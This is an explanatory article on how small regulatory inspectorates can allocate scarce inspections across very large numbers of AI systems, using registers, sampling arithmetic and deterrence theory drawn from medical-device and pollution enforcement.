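# How to allocate scarce inspection when AI systems far outnumber inspectors

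## What can an inspectorate do when it can examine only a few products?

An inspectorate is a public body that checks whether products, firms or workplaces obey the law. Few inspectorates have enough staff to examine everything, so they choose what to examine, when to examine it and whose assurances to accept for the rest. Regulators of cars, medical devices and workplaces have made these choices for decades. Small authorities now face the same choices in overseeing very large numbers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

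Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, held 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million for 2025. By comparison, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces some of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has far fewer people than there are models. Its two units for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models employed 71 people around the start of August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

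Dividing the number of repositories by the number of staff gives about 42,000 per person, but this is a poor guide to the workload. A repository is a folder that holds one model, often an altered or compressed copy of someone else's. Most attract almost no users, with 85.6% having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% accounting for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% still comes to some 44,000 repositories, or about 625 per person, though many of them are small models for a single task and so probably outside the rules that the AI Office enforces. The count also leaves out private deployments and models that customers reach only through a provider's own servers, which is how most of the leading commercial models reach people. Nor does it show how many products contain the models, though registers of AI systems, where governments keep them, could help to supply that number.

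The count for American medical devices is narrower and firmer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices for sale in the United States, had 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its public list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Each entry is one authorised design, regardless of how many copies hospitals run. The figure is a minimum because the FDA waits to add devices that don't yet have a published decision summary, according to a note on its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

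Those devices make up less than 1% of the devices the FDA oversees. The agency is responsible for more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. FDA officials told the auditors that they had too few staff for parts of the work. The agency also "does not have comprehensive information on the number and type of staff" it needs to oversee recalls, according to the report, as quoted by MedTech Dive. German agencies had similar trouble when their government asked them to estimate the work that the AI Act would bring. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that applies the Act in Germany, attributes this to the lack of any comparable earlier task.

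### Systems, providers and two kinds of error

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. An AI system is a product or service that uses a model for a purpose, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many systems. Large language models, which produce text, are the most familiar example. The provider makes an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses the system in its work. Suppose a hospital buys a scan reader from a firm that built it on another company's model. A fault in the scan reader could start with the hospital, which is the deployer, with the firm, which is the system's provider, or with the other company, which is the model's provider.

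Regulators commonly sort products into risk tiers. Products in the same tier get the same level of scrutiny because their expected harm, the likelihood of a failure weighted by its severity, looks similar. The FDA has three tiers, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), and has put most AI-enabled devices in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

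A check can go wrong in two ways. It can let a faulty or non-compliant product through (a miss) or stop a sound one (a false alarm). Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are faulty, and a check stops 30 of the faulty ones and 10 of the sound ones. It has missed 20 of the 50 faulty products, a miss rate of 40%. Yet only 20 of the 960 products that passed are faulty, about 2%. Both percentages are correct, and anyone defending the check will prefer to cite the 2%. But that figure depends heavily on how many products were faulty to begin with, whereas the miss rate measures how well the check works.

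### Ways to stretch a small staff

With risk-based sampling, inspectors examine a few products or firms and give more attention to those that could do the most harm or seem most likely to break the rules. The FDA chooses which manufacturing sites to visit this way. The German bill describes another practice, in which inspectors may buy goods anonymously, online or in shops, and test them. To draw a proper sample, inspectors need a sampling frame, a list of the products they could pick.

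Self-certification involves far less work for the authority. The maker declares that its product meets the rules, and no outsider checks it before sale. In the EU, this is one form of conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For some products, the law requires an outside body to do the assessment instead.

Review by likeness saves effort by relying on an earlier decision. The main example is the FDA's 510(k) clearance, in which a maker argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. FDA reviewers compare the two on intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. Most AI-enabled medical devices on the American market took this route, according to the Congressional Research Service. The riskiest devices go through a stricter process, premarket approval (PMA), which normally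 requires clinical evidence about the device itself.

An authority can also hand the examination to private assessors and supervise them. In the EU, for example, member states designate notified bodies, usually private organisations, to assess products before sale, and the maker pays them for the assessment.

Cars in Europe usually go through type approval, also known as homologation. An authority approves a design after tests on a few sample vehicles, and the approval covers every car the maker builds to that design, even if there are a million of them.

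Post-market surveillance begins once a product is on sale and includes checks, incident reports, investigations and recalls. In the United States, medical device makers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. FDA officials told GAO that the agency receives and reviews 2 to 4 million reports a year. Each EU state has one or more market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. For AI systems, these authorities can monitor remotely and obtain documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which also calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

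The methods differ in who looks, when, at what and at whose expense:

| Method | Who looks | When | At what unit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by risk | Public inspectors | Usually after sale | A firm's site, or a copy of a product | Mostly the public |
| Self-certification | The maker | Before sale | A design | The maker |
| Review by likeness | Public reviewers, reading the maker's file | Before sale | A design, set beside an older one | The maker, through its own tests and a fee; the public for part of the review |
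| Private assessors | An outside body that the maker hires | Before sale, often with later audits | A design, or the firm's way of working | The maker |
| Type approval | An authority, often with a test laboratory | Before sale | Sample copies that stand for a design | Mostly the maker |
| Post-market surveillance | Makers, users and the authority | After sale | A use that went wrong, traced back to a copy or a design | Makers for reports and repairs; the public for the authority |

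Regulators usually combine methods. In the United States, a moderate-risk AI system that reads medical scans will typically pass a review that compares it with a similar product already on the market. Its maker may then receive a risk-based inspection, and hospitals must report serious injuries that the system causes. Each check can catch problems that an earlier one missed.

### Why misses are hard to count

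When an authority stops a sound product, it usually learns of the mistake because the maker complains. If it misses a fault and no one else notices, there is no report or recall, and the product looks the same in the records as a sound one.

What the records do contain is the result of two unknowns:

faults found = faults present × the chance of finding each one

The number of recalls depends on both the number of faulty products and the share of them that are detected. Forty recalls could come from 50 faulty products and a detection rate of 80%, or from 400 faulty products and a rate of 10%. If an authority dismissed half its inspectors, it would probably record fewer faults even if the products stayed the same.

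The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw 3,934 medical device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, roughly two for every hundred devices it regulates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that makers had identified the problem in 96% of these recalls and the FDA in 4%. This could mean that makers know their products best and mostly report problems, or that the FDA sees little that makers do not show it. One case in GAO's report gives some support to the second explanation. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspected the maker of a warming blanket for hypothermia patients and discovered that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The maker had not reported the burns, as the law required, and had no proper procedure for doing so. It recalled the blanket in December 2024, nine months after the FDA sent it a warning letter. Without the inspection, the FDA might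 never have learned of the burns, though one case doesn't show how many similar makers it did not visit.

Recalls can also mislead in the opposite direction, because some faults arise after the earlier check. GAO gives the example of a breathing circuit whose packaging showed the date of manufacture where the expiry date belonged, an error that a reviewer clearing the design could not have found.

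A better way to count misses is to have someone else repeat the check, as state auditors did on a small scale with New York City's law on AI in hiring. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission and publish a study of whether the tool disadvantages people by race or gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review that judged the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors rechecked 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and flagged at least 17 problems where the city had flagged one, according to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law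 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. If the auditors were right, the city had caught at most about 6% of the problems. Some of the 17 may be false alarms, and the auditors may have missed others.

Complaints would not have corrected that impression, since the city received two in two years, according to the blog. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, suggests this is because job applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them. The city also had trouble finding violations where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. Even a careful second reading of published audits would not help with these employers if they have published nothing.

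The reliability of any figure on missed faults therefore depends on whether someone independent re-examined products that had already passed, and on how those products were chosen. If nobody re-examined them, the number of known faults is only a minimum. A random selection supports an estimate for the whole market. A selection based on complaints will probably overstate the problem, and one limited to firms that volunteered will probably understate it.

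### How AI systems differ from cars and implants

Most of the evidence on what these methods miss comes from older kinds of product. AI systems differ from those products in three ways, though the differences are partly a matter of degree, since cars also receive software updates and share components.

Providers change AI systems after release. The Congressional Research Service observes that the FDA's rules are based on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same in use, whereas AI-enabled devices are likely to change. A maker that changes a device has generally had to file a new submission with the agency. Since 2022, US law has also let a maker file a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

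The behaviour of AI products also depends on the setting. Software that reads medical scans has to handle different scanners and patients in a second hospital, and a chatbot's answers vary with its deployer's instructions and what users type. The Congressional Research Service says that medical devices using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, may perform differently from one environment to another, and lists this among the problems of regulating them.

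Many AI systems share one underlying model. On Hugging Face, 151,448 models derive from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and developers added roughly 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the company's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Some of these derivatives are retrained for a new task, while tens of thousands are the same models converted to another file format. Each can be used in any number of products.

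## How can an inspector find out which AI systems are in use?

Inspectors can choose only among the systems they know about. If a system is on no list, nobody can select it at random or assign it to a risk tier, and any estimate of how common faults are will leave it out.

Suppose employers in a city use 1,000 hiring tools and a register lists 500 of them. Inspectors examine all 500 and find that 10% break the rules. For the whole market:

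share at fault = (share listed × fault rate among listed) + (share unlisted × fault rate among unlisted)

The fault rate among unlisted tools could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the rate across the market could be between 5% and 55%. Checking more listed tools cannot narrow that range. Unlisted tools may well be at fault more often than listed ones, since a company that ignores a duty to register may ignore other duties.

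American device makers have to register their sites and list their devices with the FDA, as the Congressional Research Service notes, which gives the agency a frame for medical devices as a whole. For AI systems, governments have only partial lists:

| Register | Who must enter | What an entry records | Entries | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers of AI systems for listed sensitive uses; public bodies that use high-risk ones | Provider, purpose, market status | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Private deployers; many older systems |
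| China's generative AI filings | Providers of public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Model name and filing number | 1,245 services and 955 applications (October 2026) | Internal business tools; AI that is not generative |
| US federal inventory | Civilian federal agencies | Purpose, supplier, stage of development, risk label | 3,611 uses (2025) | Defence and intelligence; most research; the private sector |
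| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies | Purpose, pros and cons, impact assessments | 22 AI systems from 70 central government bodies (2024) | The private sector; many bought-in systems |
| FDA list of AI-enabled devices | Nobody; the FDA compiles it | Device, maker, date of authorisation | 1,614 devices (September 2026) | Health software that is not legally a device |

### Registers of products on the market

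The EU database has the widest reach across private industry. The AI Act names sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and education, in which an AI system may count as high-risk. Providers must register systems in these areas before selling them, and public bodies must register their use of high-risk ones. Private deployers don't have to register their use, so an inspector could find a hiring tool in the database without learning which employers use it. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally instead, according to the compliance guide *EU Database Registration Requirements*. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

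Providers must also register systems that fall in a sensitive area but that they judge not to be high-risk, for instance because the system only prepares material for a person who then decides. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty, saying it created an "excessive compliance burden", according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The EU's data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports.

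The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the duty to register but removes two of the form's nine items: the provider's summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is on sale. Providers still have to name the legal condition they rely on and, before sale, write a full assessment that national authorities can request. But an inspector in Portugal who wants to check a random sample of claims that systems are not high-risk will not be able to tell from the entries which systems are on the Portuguese market.

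The database will also start out incomplete. The main high-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, but not to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. An older hiring tool that a private employer keeps using unchanged may never have to appear in the database.

China's register is narrower but already in use. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion or mobilising people must file it with the internet regulator, and the procedure includes testing the service's answers before release. By 31 October 2026 providers had filed 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which use a model that someone else has filed, had completed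 a simpler registration with local offices. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so registered applications more than doubled in ten months.

In China, an application must display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number. An inspector who finds an application with no number has a reason to investigate it, and if a model turns out to be faulty, the regulator can look up applications built on it. The EU database has no comparable public label for tracing a hiring tool back to its underlying model. However, China's list does not cover AI that a company uses only internally, and it would not normally include a system that scores job applicants without generating text or images.

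The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of devices it has authorised, and it describes the list as not comprehensive. A device whose summary does not mention AI can therefore be missing from the list even though the FDA has reviewed it. The method also makes trends harder to interpret. Authorisations of listed devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024 (Kim, 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*), while authorisations of all devices stayed roughly level. Most of that rise is probably real, but some could come from makers describing their software as AI more often.

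The law leaves a larger gap in the FDA's list. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress has excluded several kinds of health software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration and general wellness and some software that advises clinicians. A hospital may use many such products that would never appear on the list. The list also does not show which hospitals use the devices on it, so it is more useful for choosing designs to examine than for choosing hospitals to visit.

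### Registers of government use

The US federal inventory relies instead on deployers to report what they use. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires civilian agencies to report each AI use every year, including pilots, systems still in development and recently retired ones. They record its purpose, its supplier, the data behind it and whether it is "high-impact", meaning it needs extra safeguards. For high-impact uses in full operation, they must also answer questions about testing, independent review and appeals. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part, and agencies can leave out most basic and applied research.

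GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that agencies disclosed 3,611 uses for 2025, 105% more than the previous year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase because it starts from a different 2024 total. An earlier FedScoop article counted 2,133 uses for 2024, while GovExec counted 1,757.

Even a settled total would be a poor measure of growth. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in one year after it began including research projects that it had previously left out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its AI strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. An inspector who read the increase as a surge in new systems would have misdirected staff.

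Entries also vary enormously in the scale of use they cover. An agency can report certain common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents or writing code, once for the whole organisation. A senior budget official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, FedScoop reported. A chatbot on that scale and a pilot with a handful of users could each take up a line or two in the inventory. To sample by risk, inspectors would need some measure of how many people each system affects, and the federal form has no field for this.

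### How much do registers leave out?

The most direct evidence comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer. Auditors asked 70 central government organisations, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they used or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied, and they named 433 systems. Of these, 22 (5%) were in the national Algorithm Register.

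That 5% makes the register look worse than it was. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use, while 167 were continuing experiments and 141 had already been dropped. The rules also did not require every system to be listed. Even if all 22 listed systems were in use, though, the register lacked 98 of the 120, or 82%. The auditors did not check the replies for accuracy or completeness, so the true gap may have been larger. The figures predate a government target to publish all AI systems with a substantial impact by the end of 2025, and the register may have improved since.

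One cause of the gap seems to have persisted. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026) reported on a new review by the Dutch government's internal auditors. Five of the ten organisations they examined had no process for registering algorithms bought from suppliers, and staff were not always sure whether the developer or the user had to register them. An inspector probably needs the register most for bought-in software, because many offices may be running the same product.

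American auditors found only one omission, but a more worrying one. According to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, found that the agency's AI inventory left out a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers did not. Bracken connects it with a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir. Federal contracting records describe that contract as a fraud prevention pilot. An inspector could therefore have found a trace of the project in the purchasing records even though the inventory omitted it.

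In China, the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 offending products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's July newsletter. Three months later, the two filing lists together held only 2,200 entries. If the regulator counted products the same way both times, most of the 14,000 cannot have been on either list. Many of them may not have needed to file, so their absence was not necessarily unlawful.

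None of these cases gives a reliable rate for a whole market. To estimate one, an authority could compare its register with a second list drawn up independently, for example from purchasing records. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = entries on the register × entries on the second list ÷ entries on both

Suppose a register holds 300 systems. Auditors search purchasing records and find 100 systems, of which 60 are on the register. This suggests that the register contains about 60% of all systems, so about 500 exist and 200 are unregistered. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. But a well-run agency will probably both register its systems and keep good purchasing records, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of unregistered systems too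 low. Free tools and systems that staff build themselves may appear on neither list.

### How wide should registration be?

The strongest reason to register more than the high-risk systems is that providers and deployers usually decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) points out that they have an incentive to choose the lower label to avoid stricter requirements. If that label also kept a system off the register, inspectors would have no list of lower-risk systems to check for wrong labels. *AI Omnibus*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, presents a letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed the Commission's 2025 proposal for much the same reason.

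The US inventory shows what a wider list can reveal. FedScoop reports that some agencies removed the high-impact label from entries around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact uses to meet the safeguards. Outsiders could see this because the entries remained in the inventory. Another 110 uses were in a category for systems that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, found that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. She could criticize this test because the agencies had given their reasons. The EU has now removed this kind of information from its form for exempt systems.

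A serious objection to registration is the paperwork it requires. The US Office of Management and Budget concluded that separate reports on every piece of off-the-shelf AI would be impracticable, so it allows collective entries. For a small provider, each additional form takes time from other work. But in the EU the provider of an exempt system must write an assessment anyway, and copying a short summary of it into a database should add little work. Collective entries suit spelling checkers and tools for meeting notes better than systems that affect someone's job or benefits, and the US rules already require a separate entry for any high-impact use.

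Entries also go out of date. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to the filing details of just one service, although more than 1,100 were on file when the period began. Providers update their models far more often than that, so the filings probably do not show which version is running. An annual duty to report helps only if people comply with it. The Small Business Administration posted its first inventory two months after that year's deadline, and some agencies do not keep the permanent identification numbers needed to follow an entry from year to year. A regulator could make entries expire unless the provider renews them. Inspectors would then at least know where to ask when an entry lapsed, though someone would still have to follow up.

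Critics can also argue that a register falsely reassures the public, who may take an entry as a sign that somebody has checked the system. The Dutch auditors' review gives this some support. According to Gemeente.nu, two-thirds of the 37 entries they read left the field for impact assessments empty, and nearly all the entries that were supposed to weigh pros and cons gave only the pros. But the administrative fields were almost always filled in properly, and those matter most for drawing a sample, since an inspector needs to know what the system is, what it does and whom to contact. This favours a short form that makes no claim about safety, with inspectors themselves assessing the systems they select.

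A short form will not get providers who prefer to stay hidden to register. China relies partly on other companies to reach them. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), app stores must verify that a service complies before listing it, and the regulator can take down services that have not filed. Public bodies elsewhere could also refuse to buy unregistered systems. These checks work where a product goes through an app store or a purchasing office, but would do little about a tool that an employer builds for its own use.

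## How much does a small sample reveal, and does it deter?

A few hundred random checks can show roughly how common a fault is, even in a market of a million products. But they remove almost none of the faulty products, so a small inspectorate also relies on the threat of inspection to make firms obey the rules.

### What random checks can find

Suppose a share p of the systems on a register breaks a rule, and an inspector picks systems at random and recognises every fault. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a sound system. The chance that n picks in a row all land on sound systems is (1 − p)^n, so:

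chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share at fault | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

An inspector who finds nothing wrong can also use the formula to estimate how many faulty systems there could still be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of systems are faulty, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. They calculated that a surgeon who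 has seen no cases of a complication in 100 operations cannot rule out a risk of 3%.

The size of the market hardly affects how much a sample reveals. If 1% of systems are faulty, 300 checks will find at least one faulty system 97% of the time in a market of 1,000 systems, and 95% of the time in a market of 10,000 or a million. The chance is slightly higher in the smallest market because 300 checks cover almost a third of it. A quota that grows with the market, such as the EU minimum of one test per 40,000 new vehicles, therefore gives small countries much less information than large ones.

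Estimating the violation rate takes a similar effort. If 30 of 300 randomly chosen systems break the rules, the best estimate for the market is 10%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 1,200 checks.

Knowing the rate of faulty systems does little for the people they affect. If 1,000 of the 100,000 systems in a market are faulty, 300 checks will find about three, and the other 997 or so will stay in use.

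Random checks are also poor at finding rare, severe faults. If five of the 100,000 systems could kill someone, 300 checks would have a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The same arithmetic applies to tests of a single system. Suppose an AI system that reads scans overlooks an obvious tumour once in 10,000 scans. An inspector who tests it on 300 scans has a 3% chance of seeing the error, yet hospitals that use it on a million scans a year would see about 100 such errors annually. To show with 95% confidence that the error is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the inspector would need to test about 30,000 scans without seeing it.

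All these figures hold only if inspectors recognise every fault they encounter. If they recognise only half of the faulty systems they examine, 300 checks will have a 78% chance of finding a fault present in 1% of systems, instead of 95%, and finding no faults will rule out only rates above 2%.

### How factories use samples

Manufacturers have long had to judge large quantities of goods from a few tests, especially where the test destroys the product, as firing a bullet does. The usual method is acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result.

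For example, a buyer might test 100 items and accept the lot if no more than one fails. Under this plan, the buyer would accept 99.5% of lots in which 0.1% of items are faulty, 74% of lots in which 1% are faulty, and 4% of lots in which 5% are faulty. Rejecting a lot keeps all of its faulty items out of use, including the untested ones. A survey of products already on the market cannot do this.

Skip-lot inspection, a variant listed in the textbook section *Acceptance Sampling*, saves more work by relying on the supplier's record. For example, after ten accepted lots in a row, the buyer might inspect only one lot in five, chosen at random, and return to inspecting every lot as soon as one fails. But if quality collapses while the buyer is skipping lots, an average of four bad lots will get through before the next inspection.

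Both methods depend on how they define a lot. The guide *Attribute Sampling Plans* requires the items in a lot to be produced "under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes". A hundred hiring tools from a hundred providers do not meet that condition, since a fault in one is weak evidence about the rest. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a lot is probably all copies of one version of one system, with each update starting a new lot. An authority could examine every version from a new provider until several had passed, then one in five.

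### When does the threat of inspection deter?

The standard theory of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker, an economist, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in some other way. An offender keeps the gain if nobody catches them and pays a penalty if somebody does. For a firm that cares about average profit and not about risk, all that matters is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Becker used a single probability, that of conviction. For inspections it helps to split this in two, so that a firm complies if:

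chance of inspection × chance that the inspection finds the fault × penalty > gain from cheating

The penalty here includes everything the firm loses when caught, including fines and lost customers. Suppose an authority inspects 500 of 100,000 systems a year. The chance of inspection is 1 in 200, so to deter a violation, the penalty must exceed 200 times the gain if inspectors find every fault, and 400 times the gain if they find half. For a provider that saves €50,000 by skipping bias tests, the penalty would have to exceed €10 million in the first case and €20 million in the second.

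The condition suggests that an authority could save money by halving inspections and doubling fines, since a risk-neutral firm would be deterred just as much. Becker took this reasoning to its extreme, a tiny chance of an enormous penalty, but noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. He also cited research on serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. If firms respond in the same way, extra inspections would deter more than a proportionate rise in fines, though data on robbers and burglars are a weak guide to how software companies behave.

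Bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps also limit the fines that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can impose, according to *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018). If an AI provider has only €1 million in assets, raising its fine above that amount adds no deterrence. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) points out that firms can leave a regulated activity, and argues that a smaller penalty may work better than the largest possible one where regulators also reward good records.

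The people who decide whether to cheat may not bear the penalty either. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether it targets the company or the managers. They also warn that lower penalties for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable and so increase the harm.

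A threat can deter only the firms that hear of it and believe it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American firms about a severe environmental penalty against another company in their industry, and 42% could identify the case. 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said that learning of such cases had led them to act, though firms may overstate their own response. Direct experience may affect firms more than news does. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* reports a Norwegian field trial in which announcing more audits had no effect, but an audit substantially improved a firm's later compliance.

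### Why do firms comply when inspections are rare?

Becker's condition implies that firms will often cheat when inspections are rare and fines are low. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington summarised American evidence on pollution control that seemed to contradict this. Authorities seldom monitored most polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet polluters apparently complied much of the time. Economists later called this the Harrington paradox.

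Harrington's model explains how compliance could survive under these conditions. The regulator divides firms into a lightly watched group and a closely watched group, and moves them between the two according to their record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students with these numbers:

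| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| What moves a firm to the other group | An inspection that finds a violation | An inspection that finds compliance, followed by a 90% chance of release |

Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period. In the closely watched group, the expected fine for cheating is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would cheat. But a firm that complies also has a 45% chance each period of returning to the lightly watched group, where it can cheat for an expected fine of 10. If the firm values each period at 90% of the one before, always cheating will cost it 1,500 from then on, while complying when closely watched and cheating when lightly watched will cost about 877. The firm therefore complies until its release. This result depends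 on a high enough chance of release. If the chance of release after a clean inspection falls from 90% to 10%, complying when closely watched and cheating when lightly watched will cost about 1,737, and the firm does better to cheat all the time.

Even when the scheme works, it secures only partial compliance. With a 90% chance of release, this firm spends about 69% of its time in the lightly watched group, where it cheats. Still, the scheme does better than spreading the same inspections evenly. The firm would then face a constant inspection rate of about 29% and, at a flat fine of 300, an expected fine of 88 per period, which is too little to make it comply at all.

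The students responded in the direction the model predicts, but less sharply. In the closely watched group, with compliance at 200 and a 90% chance of release, they violated 37% of the time, although the model predicts no violations. With a 10% chance of release, they violated 49% of the time, although it predicts they always would. They played for a median of $12.75, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to such incentives than of how companies do.

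Evidence from American air pollution control gives the idea more support. The EPA labels the worst offenders "high priority violators". Blundell and colleagues report that from 2007 to 2013, regulators inspected compliant plants in 8.5% of quarters, ordinary violators in 23.4% and high priority violators in 39.6%. Fines averaged $40 per quarter for compliant plants and about $8,000 for high priority violators. One Texas oil refinery received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene, a toxic chemical. When it had a minor release the next year, the regulator doubled the fine because of the label. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

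Plants were compliant in 95.6% of the quarterly records, which is consistent with Harrington's paradox. The true rate is probably lower, because a plant counts as compliant until an inspection or its own report reveals a violation. The stronger evidence comes from a model of how plants weigh the cost of investing against the cost of scrutiny. In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that without escalating penalties, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage constant would require 519% more in fines. These estimates come from simulations rather than a trial, but they are based on more than two million quarterly records.

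Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that the paradox largely disappeared in Norway. The pollution authority inspected firms with a duty to report about once every 27 months and considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections. Yet inspectors found violations in 79% of visits between 1997 and 2002, and major ones in 12%. These rates overstate the problem among all firms because the authority visits risky and suspect firms more often. A violator usually received a warning letter and faced prosecution only if it failed to respond. Minor violations, which cost a firm little, were common, while persistent serious ones, which could lead to prison, were rare, roughly as Becker's theory predicts. Nyborg and Telle add that one of Harrington's sources contained evidence of widespread violations.

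Their data are still compatible with Harrington's remedy. Inspectors returned about eight months sooner to firms they had marked for closer attention, and 76% of the firms with one of the two worst ratings received one of the two best at the next visit. Some of those firms would have improved anyway, since a firm inspected at its worst is likely to do better the next time.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold when the regulator does not know each firm's compliance costs, as is normally the case. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggested an alternative model in which a regulator may tolerate violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others.

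*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2022), a study of American water pollution, found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent rather than frequent violators. Threatening a firm that rarely offends takes few resources because the regulator seldom has to carry out the threat. This is a reason not to let firms with good records off as lightly as in the students' game, though it doesn't rule out escalation altogether. The 2018 version of the air pollution research also found that escalating fines more steeply than the EPA already did would achieve little.

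### Which assumptions fail for AI systems?

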